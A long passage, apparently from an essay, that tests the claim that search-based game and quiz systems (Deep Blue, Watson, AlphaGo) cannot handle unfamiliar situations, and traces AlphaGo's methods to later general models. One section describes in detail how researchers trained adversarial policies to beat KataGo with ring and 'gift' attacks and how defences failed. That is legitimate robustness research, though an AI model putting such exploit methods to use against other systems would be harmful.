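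Category names are unreliable guides to the answer. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Markoff that in past games the answers under a heading like "U.S. cities" had included countries, European cities and mayors, so DeepQA had learned to give category names little weight. Rashid (2011), in *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, reports Ferrucci's view that Watson would have given American cities more weight if the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city". In The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?*, a former IBM employee says the team had once used categories to rule answers out, which would have eliminated Toronto, but switched the feature off because Watson got more answers right without it.

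The rest of the clue gave Watson little help. The New Atlantis (2011) points out that none of its words is strongly associated with Chicago, so a text search would be unlikely to find the city. The second half, "its second largest, for a World War II battle", makes sense only if the reader carries over "airport" and "is named" from the first. The solver must then find one city that satisfies both halves, and few documents would state the two facts together. Some misleading evidence favored Toronto, since there are American towns with that name and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League.

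Watson had so little evidence for any candidate that its confidence was low. Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (2019) quotes the journalist Stephen Baker, who wrote a book on the project and puts the confidence at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. Watson would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer. The mistake cost it $947 of its $36,681. Rashid's report links this small bet to Watson's low confidence in its answer, but that can't be right because players bet before they see the clue.

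In Newswise's *What We Learned from Watson’s Toronto Answer on Jeopardy*, the sociologist Trevor Pinch says the error shows that Watson lacks embodiment, the informal knowledge that comes from having a body and living in the world. This is close to the tea objection, but Toronto is a poor example of it, because anyone with an atlas could rule the city out, and by Ferrucci's account a small change of wording would have helped Watson do so. Pinch makes a stronger point when he says that answering a clue of about 25 words is very different from helping a distraught airline passenger, whose problem is open-ended and may have no single right answer.

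### How broad Watson was

Watson covered far more subjects than a chess program does. In a sample of 20,000 clues, IBM found 2,500 different words naming the type of answer wanted, and the 200 most common accounted for less than half of the clues. A team could not have prepared a separate list of answers for each type. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

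The form of the task was much narrower. Every clue was a short text with a short answer, usually a name or a phrase, that someone had already written down. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, as well as categories that the host has to explain. In one such category, players must split a word into two postal abbreviations and name the states, so "Vain" gives Virginia and Indiana. A person can follow a new rule like this after hearing it once, and changed rules are one kind of unfamiliar situation that matters for the tea objection.

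Watson also made mistakes that few people would make. When asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won Olympic gold in 1904, it answered "leg", when the oddity was that he was missing a leg. Lieberman (2011), in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, explains that recognising an oddity requires knowing what is normal, which is rarely written down because everyone knows it already. Watson also repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given, but this isn't evidence about its grasp of language, because IBM had not given it any way to hear the other players.

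The New Atlantis concluded that Watson was essentially a search engine with some basic language processing added. Most clues contain distinctive keywords, so a Google search for them often finds a page with the answer. By this account, Watson used existing methods in a new setting, and its failures with puns and multi-step clues showed how little language it could handle.

Readers of the article replied that finding a page that contains the answer is far easier than picking out the answer, and Lieberman agrees that picking it out is the hard part. IBM's tests support them. A system based purely on text search did poorly and could barely distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. PIQUANT, which did use language processing, managed only 13%. The New Atlantis is right that most of the techniques were familiar, and Ferrucci and colleagues themselves call many of them well understood. The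 advance was in combining them so that Watson could pool their evidence and its confidence in an answer reflected how likely the answer was to be right. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of AI at Stanford University, asked who would have thought it possible 20 years earlier.

Neither view supports the first premise of the tea objection, that Watson won by search within fixed rules. In *Extending Game-Based AI Research into the Wild*, the IBM researchers Tesauro and Campbell (2016) call board games "clean" because programmers can specify the legal moves and the outcome exactly. They describe *Jeopardy!* as a first step towards "messy" tasks, for which nobody can do this. Thomas Haigh's phrase "statistical brute force" fits Watson only loosely, because although Watson used a great deal of computation, most of it went on about 100 selected candidates. Whether Watson understood any of the answers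 is a separate question. John Searle denied that it did, saying that it did not know it had won.

IBM also ran a small test of transfer, which means using what a system has learned on one task to do another with less new training. The Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, had a set of factual questions in simpler language than *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2008, DeepQA answered about 35% of them correctly without any changes. The team then spent a few weeks adding components from older TREC systems and retraining the ranking on TREC questions, and accuracy rose above 60%. The older systems, which their designers had built for this purpose, had scored below 50% on the same questions. So DeepQA was more general than the finished Watson, at least for answering factual questions.

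### Watson in medicine

Medicine was a much harder test for Watson. Markoff reported that IBM planned to announce a project the day after the final episode with Columbia University and the University of Maryland. Together they would build an assistant that doctors could question, possibly within 18 months.

To adapt DeepQA to medicine, IBM had to replace or retrain much of it, using medical texts, medical answer types and new questions with known answers from which to learn the weights. IBM's researchers began close to the original task, with questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz competition for trainee doctors. Advising on a real patient differs from answering quiz questions because the input is a long record full of abbreviations and gaps. The best treatment also may not appear in any document, since it depends on the patient's other illnesses and what the hospital can offer.

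The best-known product, Watson for Oncology, came from a partnership with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. According to Tesauro and Campbell, it was designed to extract the key facts from a patient's record, rank possible treatments and link each to supporting evidence. It drew on more than 290 journals and 200 textbooks, along with literature and reasoning that the hospital's doctors had selected. This is IBM's description of the design and includes no results.

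The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a separate system, starting with leukaemia. Auditors for the University of Texas System found that the project had cost more than $62 million by 2016. The hospital let IBM's contract lapse without bringing the system into clinical use. The auditors criticised how MD Anderson had awarded and paid for the contracts, and noted that the pilot did not work with the hospital's new electronic records system. They said their findings were not a judgement on the science.

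Studies of Watson for Oncology mostly measured how often it agreed with doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues reported in *Annals of Oncology* in 2018 that it agreed with a panel of specialists in Bangalore on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. They used a generous standard, counting a case as agreement if the panel chose a treatment that Watson either recommended or listed for consideration. In a South Korean study of colon cancer, agreement was only about half counting only recommended treatments, and about two-thirds including those listed for consideration. Neither study shows whether patients did better. A program can agree with doctors who are wrong, and a disagreement may only reflect local prices or insurance rules.

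In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. According to the documents, this happened because Watson was trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Press reports put the price at more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health companies.

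Only part of this history supports the claim, often made, that Watson's skill did not transfer. DeepQA worked best when many texts stated the answer and it could learn from thousands of past questions which evidence to trust, and cancer treatment offers neither. But the invented patients were a data problem that might have harmed a much more general system too, and the contracts and the change of records system at MD Anderson were management failures. IBM's marketing made things worse by promising a product within months and using the name Watson for systems that had little in common with the quiz machine. Watson for Oncology also relied so heavily on the judgement of one hospital's doctors that its record is weak evidence for or against DeepQA.

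In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates general-purpose language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then to follow instructions and reason. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult simulated cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. OpenAI's GPT-5, one of those general-purpose models, reached 78.9% on its own with a short prompt, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

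## What these systems do in unfamiliar situations

The second premise of the tea objection is that search within fixed rules cannot handle unfamiliar situations. A situation can be unfamiliar to a program in at least four ways: the position is new but the rules are the same, a rule or the board size has changed, the game is different, or the task is of a different kind, such as making tea.

| Situation | Deep Blue | Watson | AlphaGo |
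|---|---|---|---|
| New position or clue, same rules | Usually copes | Usually copes | Usually copes |
| Changed rule or board | Needs new programming, perhaps new chips | Untested, since the match left out categories with special rules | Needs new rules and new training |
| Different game | Cannot play | About 35% right on another set of quiz questions | Cannot play |
| Different kind of task | Cannot attempt it | Cannot attempt it | Cannot attempt it |

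Game-playing programs do not generally fail in new positions. Nearly every position beyond the opening is new, so a program that couldn't handle new ones would start losing as soon as its opening book ran out. Search helps in these positions because it works out the consequences of each move afresh. Watson also met new clues all the time and got most of those it attempted right, despite errors like "Toronto".

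A defender of the premise can reasonably reply that most new positions look a lot like old ones. Rare kinds of legal position are a harder test, and game programs have failed badly in some of them.

### The blocked pawns

*Chess / Deep Blue seizure* (Hartston, 1996) describes a chess position that fooled most programs of the time. White is far behind in material, but a wall of pawns across the board traps Black's two rooks and bishop, so White can draw by moving the king back and forth. One of White's pawns can capture a rook, but doing so opens the wall, and Black eventually wins.

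Most programs took the rook. Every line they searched left White two rooks behind if it left the rook alone, but only one behind if it took it, because Black's breakthrough came later than the programs could search. Minimax therefore chose the capture. To avoid the mistake, a program had to search far enough to reach the breakthrough or be able to recognise that nothing would ever get through the wall.

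Programmers had taught some chess programs about completely blocked pawns, but those programs also went wrong when Hartston replaced the capturing pawn with a bishop. A person who has seen the first version has little trouble with the second, and Hartston thought this kind of generalisation was the harder problem. He wrote that machines could not learn a new concept from an example, and that they could take over once somebody solved that problem.

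Later programs do better, though they may still misjudge positions that they play correctly. The Penrose Institute, which studies consciousness, designed and published a similar puzzle to confound chess computers. White has only a king and four pawns, and according to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness*, a computer would normally count the position as a win for Black, though an average player should see that a draw is possible. Corbit, in *Penrose Puzzle*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, expected every strong program to misjudge the position but still draw it in play. A contributor to *Can you solve Penrose's chess problem and win a bonus prize?* explained that modern programs search forcing moves especially deeply, so they soon find that the tempting captures lose.

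Before that, programs did lose real games because of blocked positions. Cloutier (2017), in *A chess problem solvable by intuition but not by computers*, recalls a game in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura kept the position closed against the program Rybka. Chess is drawn if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, and Rybka, which was well ahead, gave back some pawns to avoid this. Nakamura then advanced his own pawns, but this came too many moves later for Rybka's search to have found it. Cloutier adds that the trick doesn't work against more recent programs.

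These are remarks by forum members, not systematic tests, but they agree with each other. The programs now find the right moves without the concept of a wall that nothing can cross. They can draw the game this way, but their wrong evaluation suggests that they avoid Hartston's problem of learning the concept rather than solve it.

### Move 78

AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol also followed a surprising move. In the fourth game, on 13 March 2016, AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Then Lee played move 78, which fans soon named the Touch of God. AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move and resigned after move 180.

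WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's tweet that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well until move 87, and his clarification that he only meant the output of the value network. That output was about 70% at move 79, when the game had already turned, and stayed favourable until it dived at move 87.

Michael Redmond, a professional who commented on the match in English, called move 78 brilliant on the day. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond went through the game again and decided the move didn't work. If Redmond is right, a correct reply would have kept AlphaGo ahead. AlphaGo probably went wrong because its search had neglected a move that the policy network rated very unlikely.

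Once it was behind, AlphaGo began to play threats that any competent opponent could answer. SmartGo's *Wishful thinking* attributes this to the search. In some simulations the opponent ignores the threat, so the threat appears to have a small chance of working and its average result rises. The value network could detect that the exchange made AlphaGo's position worse, but the program had no way to use that evaluation to override the simulations. The premise would lead one to expect this harm from the search.

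Aja Huang, a member of DeepMind's team, said in June 2016 that the team had since fixed this weakness and that the program now kept its advantage after move 78. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed the game with KataGo, a later program, which kept a comfortable lead in the continuation. Like AlphaGo, KataGo chooses its moves by tree search guided by neural networks, so the general method could handle the position that beat AlphaGo.

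### How a weak program beat KataGo

David Wu, an American programmer, released the open-source program KataGo in 2019. It learned by playing against itself, and it is much stronger than any human player in normal games. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but he started each game with two extra stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as saying that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on those terms.

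Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo in almost every game, though the program itself plays Go at the level of a beginner. It began as a neural network that played at random, and it trained against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The program learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

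An attacker playing at random would lose every game against KataGo at full strength and learn little. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weaker version of KataGo, then against stronger versions as it improved. After that, they gradually increased how much KataGo searched before each move.

Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed before it had secured its territory under the scoring rules that computers use. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost every game. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it exposed a more serious weakness.

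In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The new attacker places a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones link up in a closed ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo defends the ring too late and loses so many stones that it loses the game. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move as late as move 189. They thought even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it.

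KataGo's strength depends on how many simulations it runs per move, and it lost less often when it ran more. With 4,096 simulations, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million simulations and 72% of 50 with ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. The researchers also compared pairs of positions that differed in the colour or place of one or two stones, so that only one position had a complete ring. The change barely affected who was winning but dramatically changed KataGo's evaluation, which is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error.

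The attacker beats KataGo, which beats every professional, but it plays badly against people. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it was still ranked as a beginner.

A person can use the same method without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on that server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues say a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more Go programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

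This supports part of the second premise. The rings are legal positions under unchanged rules, but they seldom occur in normal games, and a program far stronger than any human misjudges them. According to the premise, search is at fault, but here the error seems to come from what the network learned. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake after about 1,600 simulations and ran the search again for longer. With 50,000 simulations it preferred a winning move in five positions, and with 500,000 in eight. Search was correcting the network's mistake, but slowly, and in five harder positions KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

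### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games against the same version running 4,096 simulations per move.

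Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For one, they ran nine rounds of training, in each of which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. For the other, they built a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. KataGo's networks combine local patterns into larger ones, which Wu had suggested might explain why they misjudge large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

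New attackers beat all three defences. The table gives their results along with the number of simulations per move that the defending program ran.

| Defence | Attack | Simulations | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more such positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
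| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same version | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason. The sacrifice apparently relies on taking one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

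The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR AI, the ring attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations. The newly trained attacker in the arms race won 4% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations instead of 512. Defending against any single fixed attack takes few resources, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work.

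But KataGo did not learn the general lesson from its examples. After seeing many rings, the nine-round version usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but a ring of a slightly different shape could still defeat it. To a human player, the differences between these rings are subtle and don't make them harder to handle. The vision transformer failed too, so the researchers suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program only plays an opponent with its own strengths and blind spots.

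### Changed rules and altered games

Search can help a program adapt when someone changes a rule. A minimax program that receives a correct new list of legal moves will search under the new rule at once, but its evaluation function reflects the old game and may no longer rate positions accurately. AlphaGo would have the same problem with its policy and value networks, which DeepMind built for a 19-by-19 board. KataGo can play on boards from 7-by-7 to 19-by-19, but only because its training included all those sizes, so a smaller board in that range isn't unfamiliar to it.

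Researchers have studied small changes most thoroughly in video games. The programs they test usually use reinforcement learning to learn which action to take for what is on the screen, and most do no tree search. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, then a leading learning method, on the standard version of Breakout and tested it on altered versions without further training. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks.

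In one version of the game, the researchers only moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points, or 11.1 when it also received information about the objects on the screen. The researchers' own system, the Schema Network, averaged 41.4. It learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and uses them to plan. When the researchers added an extra wall in the middle of the screen, it scored 35.2, against 9.6 for the better version of A3C.

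The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers worked for Vicarious, the company that developed the Schema Network, and they didn't report A3C's score on the standard game, so their figures don't show exactly how far its score fell. The Schema Network also needs a separate vision system to identify objects, and the game it played was simple and fully predictable. Even so, the system that planned ahead adapted better than the one that only reacted, which is some evidence against the premise that search makes systems adapt poorly.

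Later learning methods have the same problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered a range of old Atari games, mostly to make them easier. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a program can learn to watch the opponent instead of the ball. The researchers made the opponent stand still after each of its shots. This should help the player, but it removes the cue that such a program relies on.

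About 130 ordinary people recruited online each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then an altered version. People did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the best of the standard learning programs tested, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

IMPALA's average on the altered games was still above that of expert human players, and a system that works with objects instead of raw pixels lost only about 20% of its score overall. The paper's title claims more than these results support, because each program had seen only one version of one game, while the human participants had a lifetime of experience with moving objects. Still, the experiments show that a high score on one fixed version of a game is poor evidence that a program has learned the game as a person would. The ARC-AGI tests address this more directly by giving a system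 tasks it has not seen before.

### When a task cannot reach the system

AlphaGo's networks accept only Go positions, so nobody can enter a chess position, the rules of another game or a picture of a kitchen. The program can answer only with a point on the board. Deep Blue's chips likewise accept only chess positions. Watson could take in any short text, including a question about making tea, but it would have replied with a name or a phrase from its library.

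AlphaGo's inability to make tea is a different kind of failure from KataGo's trouble with rings. KataGo received the position and had legal moves that would have saved it, but played others. AlphaGo cannot receive the task of making tea at all, so its failure is not evidence about search. The failure does confirm that AlphaGo is narrow, because a system that cannot receive a task cannot learn to do it either.

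### People fail too

The obvious reply to the KataGo results is that people also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. If such mistakes ruled out general intelligence, people wouldn't have it either. Shin Jin-seo lost the first game of his 2026 match after struggling with an unfamiliar move near a corner, despite starting with a large advantage. The people who played the altered Atari games did clearly worse at *Ms. Pac-Man* when the maze changed.

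The attack on KataGo was also unfair because the attacker could practise indefinitely against an opponent that never changed. Nobody can do this to a human champion, who would remember the earlier games. We don't know what weaknesses someone might find in a person whose memory was reset after every game.

The remaining difference is how quickly people and programs detect and correct a failure. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning usually stayed above 99% until the ring was almost lost, and the copy the researchers attacked lost in the same way hundreds of times. By contrast, Shin changed his opening after his defeat and won the second game two days later, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to tell novice players how to defend against the ring attack, but KataGo needed months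 of extra training on positions Wu had selected, and new variants of the attack still beat it.

This difference is partly a design choice. KataGo's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it cannot learn from a loss unless its developers retrain it. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program update itself while an attacker is still looking for weaknesses. It could then respond to a defeat sooner, but their nine-round experiment suggests it would also have to learn more from each defeat.

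## Whether AlphaGo's learning method leads to general systems

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol could only play Go, and DeepMind claimed generality only for the method that produced it. A trained system consists of network weights and the search that uses them. The method is the procedure that turned experience into those weights, and engineers can run it again on a different task to get a different system. So AlphaGo's inability to play chess or make tea is no evidence about whether its method could produce a program that can.

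### What DeepMind claimed and what the sceptics replied

Hassabis's *Strachey Lecture* (2016), given in Oxford less than two weeks before the match with Lee, sets out two requirements for DeepMind's algorithms. They should learn from raw data, without programmers writing in the solution, and the same algorithm should work on many different tasks. Deep Blue met neither requirement. It couldn't even play noughts and crosses unless someone reprogrammed it from scratch, whereas Kasparov could nearly match it at chess and also speak several languages, drive a car and tie his shoelaces. AlphaGo's own developer therefore made essentially the same objection as the tea one before Sharkey did.

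DeepMind's best evidence for generality at that point came from Atari video games. A single learning program, with the same settings for every game, learned to play dozens of them from only the screen pixels and the score. After about 500 games of Breakout, it had found that the best strategy was to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball round the back, which the researchers hadn't known. But the program had to be trained separately on each game, and each training run produced a different network.

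Hassabis also argued that reinforcement learning could lead all the way to human-level intelligence. The brain uses a form of it that relies on dopamine, so he thought a perfected version should be sufficient. But brains do much more than reinforcement learning, so their example shows only that it can be part of a general intelligence. Later in the same lecture, Hassabis said that memory and other advances would be necessary too.

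In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, Hassabis used a household example much like Sharkey's. He said that nobody can pre-program a robot to tidy a house, because every house has a different layout and changes from day to day, so the robot would have to learn.

Sceptics doubted that AlphaGo's kind of learning would lead to general systems. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in Scientific American that specialisation is an advantage. When two otherwise equal devices compete at one task, the more streamlined one wins because it has no abilities that the task doesn't need. A hoe digs up roots better than a hand axe, but it is worse at cutting wood. On this view, AlphaGo's win gave reason to expect more narrow machines but not a general one.

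In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI* (2016), Jean-Christophe Baillie, the founder of Novaquark, granted that AlphaGo had solved a hard problem but denied that its approach would lead to AGI. He wrote that a general machine has to make sense of the world for itself, while in existing programs the designer provides all the meaning. Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI* (2017), a summary of his argument, lists four things the machine must do: find structure in the information it receives, connect that structure to the world, come to share meanings with others, and have some motive to act. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had dealt well only with finding structure. Baillie held that there is "no AI without robotics" because connecting that structure to the world takes a body.

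Synced illustrates the problem with a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who tried to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would go from one meaningless symbol to the next without learning what any of them stands for.

Hassabis agreed with more of Baillie's argument than its title suggests. He told an Oxford audience that a thinking machine has to be grounded in a rich stream of perception and action. He chose simulated worlds over robots for practical reasons, since a simulation can supply unlimited training data, run thousands of copies at once and keep score.

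John Langford of Microsoft Research raised two narrower doubts. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, he thought it unclear whether AlphaGo's algorithm would extend to other board games, because Monte Carlo tree search was known to be unusually effective in Go and works less well in some of them. He also noticed that the Atari program did badly on about a quarter of its games, and suspected that it never found rewards many steps away because it explored only by making small random changes to what it already did. Unlike Baillie's argument, these doubts were easy to test, and DeepMind soon tested both.

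### What AlphaGo's successors no longer needed

In the March 2016 interview, Hassabis said DeepMind would try learning from self-play alone, without human games. He expected this to take longer, perhaps a few months, and not to make the program stronger, but he was wrong about both. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, began with random moves. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that it trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. It then beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, according to Google DeepMind (2017).

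AlphaGo Zero improved so quickly because its network learned from its own search. Training moved the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits each move had received in the search, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, the network gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search divided its 100 visits 80, 19 and 1. Training would push the network towards 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better targets. Silver reports in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that the program also developed strategies that offered new insights into the game.

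AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and dropped two assumptions that AlphaGo Zero had made about Go. One was that a position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected, which isn't true in chess because pawns move in only one direction. The other was that every game ends in a win or a loss. AlphaZero used almost the same settings to learn Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Earlier chess programmers had found Monte Carlo tree search weak in chess, so this result settled Langford's doubt about other board games.

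MuZero, from 2019, no longer needed the game's rules for its search. Instead, it uses a learned model with three parts. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. The second predicts how those numbers will change after a given action, and whether the action will earn a reward. The third predicts move probabilities and the final result, as AlphaZero's network does. The search runs entirely on these predictions. The model doesn't have to reproduce the board, as long as it predicts what matters for choosing a move. MuZero still gets the legal moves in the current position and the winner from the real game.

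| Program | What it no longer needed | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games | 4.9 million games in 3 days | Beat the AlphaGo that played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero | Design for one game | Chess: 44 million games in 9 hours. Shogi: 24 million in 12 hours. Go: 140 million in 13 days | Beat the best chess and shogi programs, and won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero | Rules for its search | A million training steps per board game, 20 billion frames per Atari game | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record average on 57 Atari games |

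MuZero's method worked for three board games and 57 video games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, which produced 60 narrow systems. Like Deep Blue, the network trained on chess could not play Go.

These results count against part of Littman's argument. Using a general learning method did not make AlphaZero weaker, since it beat programs that experts had spent decades tuning for a single game. His argument still holds for the trained networks, because each winning network was specialized for one game.

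Langford's other doubt, about exploration, held up for a while. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must get through a long series of ladders, ropes and traps before scoring anything, and MuZero scored zero. Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020 that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games tested, including that one. So exploration seems to have been the problem, as Langford had said.

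All of these programs still needed a clear score and a vast number of attempts. Twenty billion frames of an Atari game is more than ten years of non-stop play. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* quotes Hassabis saying in December 2018 that board games are "quite easy in some ways", because it is clear how each move changes the game's state, and that the real world is much trickier. MuZero showed that a program can learn how states change, but it learned by playing millions of real games. Nobody can arrange that many attempts in a kitchen, as a computer can for chess.

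DeepMind's successes outside games are weaker evidence for AlphaGo's method than they seem. The London Review of Books (2016) called the Atari algorithm almost completely generic and said it had cut the electricity bill for cooling a Google data centre by up to 40%. DeepMind's account of that project, however, describes networks that learned from past sensor readings to predict energy use, with no self-play. DeepMind's most celebrated result, AlphaFold 2, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and brought Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It learned mainly from structures that scientists had already worked out, without self-play or tree search. These systems show how widely neural networks can be used, but not that AlphaGo's combination of techniques carries over.

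In 2021 DeepMind produced a single system with some breadth by training agents on a huge variety of games in a simulated three-dimensional world. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* describes how a trained agent could make a decent first attempt at games nobody had taught it, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo had, but their training was more varied. This suggests that AlphaGo and its successors were narrow largely because each network was given only one game.

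### How general systems arrived by another route

Language models took varied training much further, because the single task of predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text includes many others. A model needs some French to continue "the French for cheese is", and some arithmetic to finish a worked sum. Further training on instructions and on people's ratings of the answers makes these abilities easier to use. The same set of weights can then translate, write programs and explain a tax form.

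In 2016, Hassabis and Baillie both expected a general system to get its knowledge from perceiving and acting. The first broad language models had no body and learned only from text, rather like Harnad's student with a library instead of a dictionary. Baillie could reply that such a model still doesn't know what its words mean. But his article made a different claim, that programs without their own grasp of meaning would have only a narrow domain of expertise, and that prediction failed.

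Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, use some of the techniques that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

Reinforcement learning came back as a way to teach language models to reason. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training raised the share of problems its R1-Zero model solved in an American school mathematics competition from about 16% to 71%, without using worked solutions at that stage. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch, R1-Zero started from a language model already trained on a large amount of human text.

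Search came back as extra computation when a system answers a question. The system most similar to AlphaGo is AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search to prove mathematical statements. It works in a formal language, so a proof checker can verify every step. AlphaProof therefore searches within fixed rules, where a valid step is like a legal move and a finished proof is like a win. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal.

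A year later, an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, solved five of the six problems and reached the gold standard. Hassabis says its approach was inspired by AlphaGo. A general model had thus overtaken two specialists in a year. Littman's principle survives, because the systems weren't "otherwise equal" (Gemini was newer and much larger), but it wasn't much help in predicting this result.

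Hassabis has an obvious interest in tracing all this back to AlphaGo, which is only partly its source. Reinforcement learning is much older, as Samuel's draughts program shows. AlphaGo's kind of tree search has also been hard to apply to ordinary language. DeepSeek reported that its attempt to use Monte Carlo tree search was unsuccessful because text can continue in far more ways than a chess game and it was hard to train a good value network for half-finished answers. Many reasoning models instead write out one long chain of thought and turn back when an approach fails.

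The original AlphaGo learned in the same order as language models do, first by imitating people and then by trial and error. Its successor AlphaGo Zero showed that a Go program can skip the imitation, but general systems get most of their breadth from imitating people.

### Joining many narrow systems

Connecting enough narrow systems might also lead to a general one. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed this idea at length at Oxford under the name "comprehensive AI services". He uses "service" to mean a system that performs some kind of task, such as translating or designing an aircraft part. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

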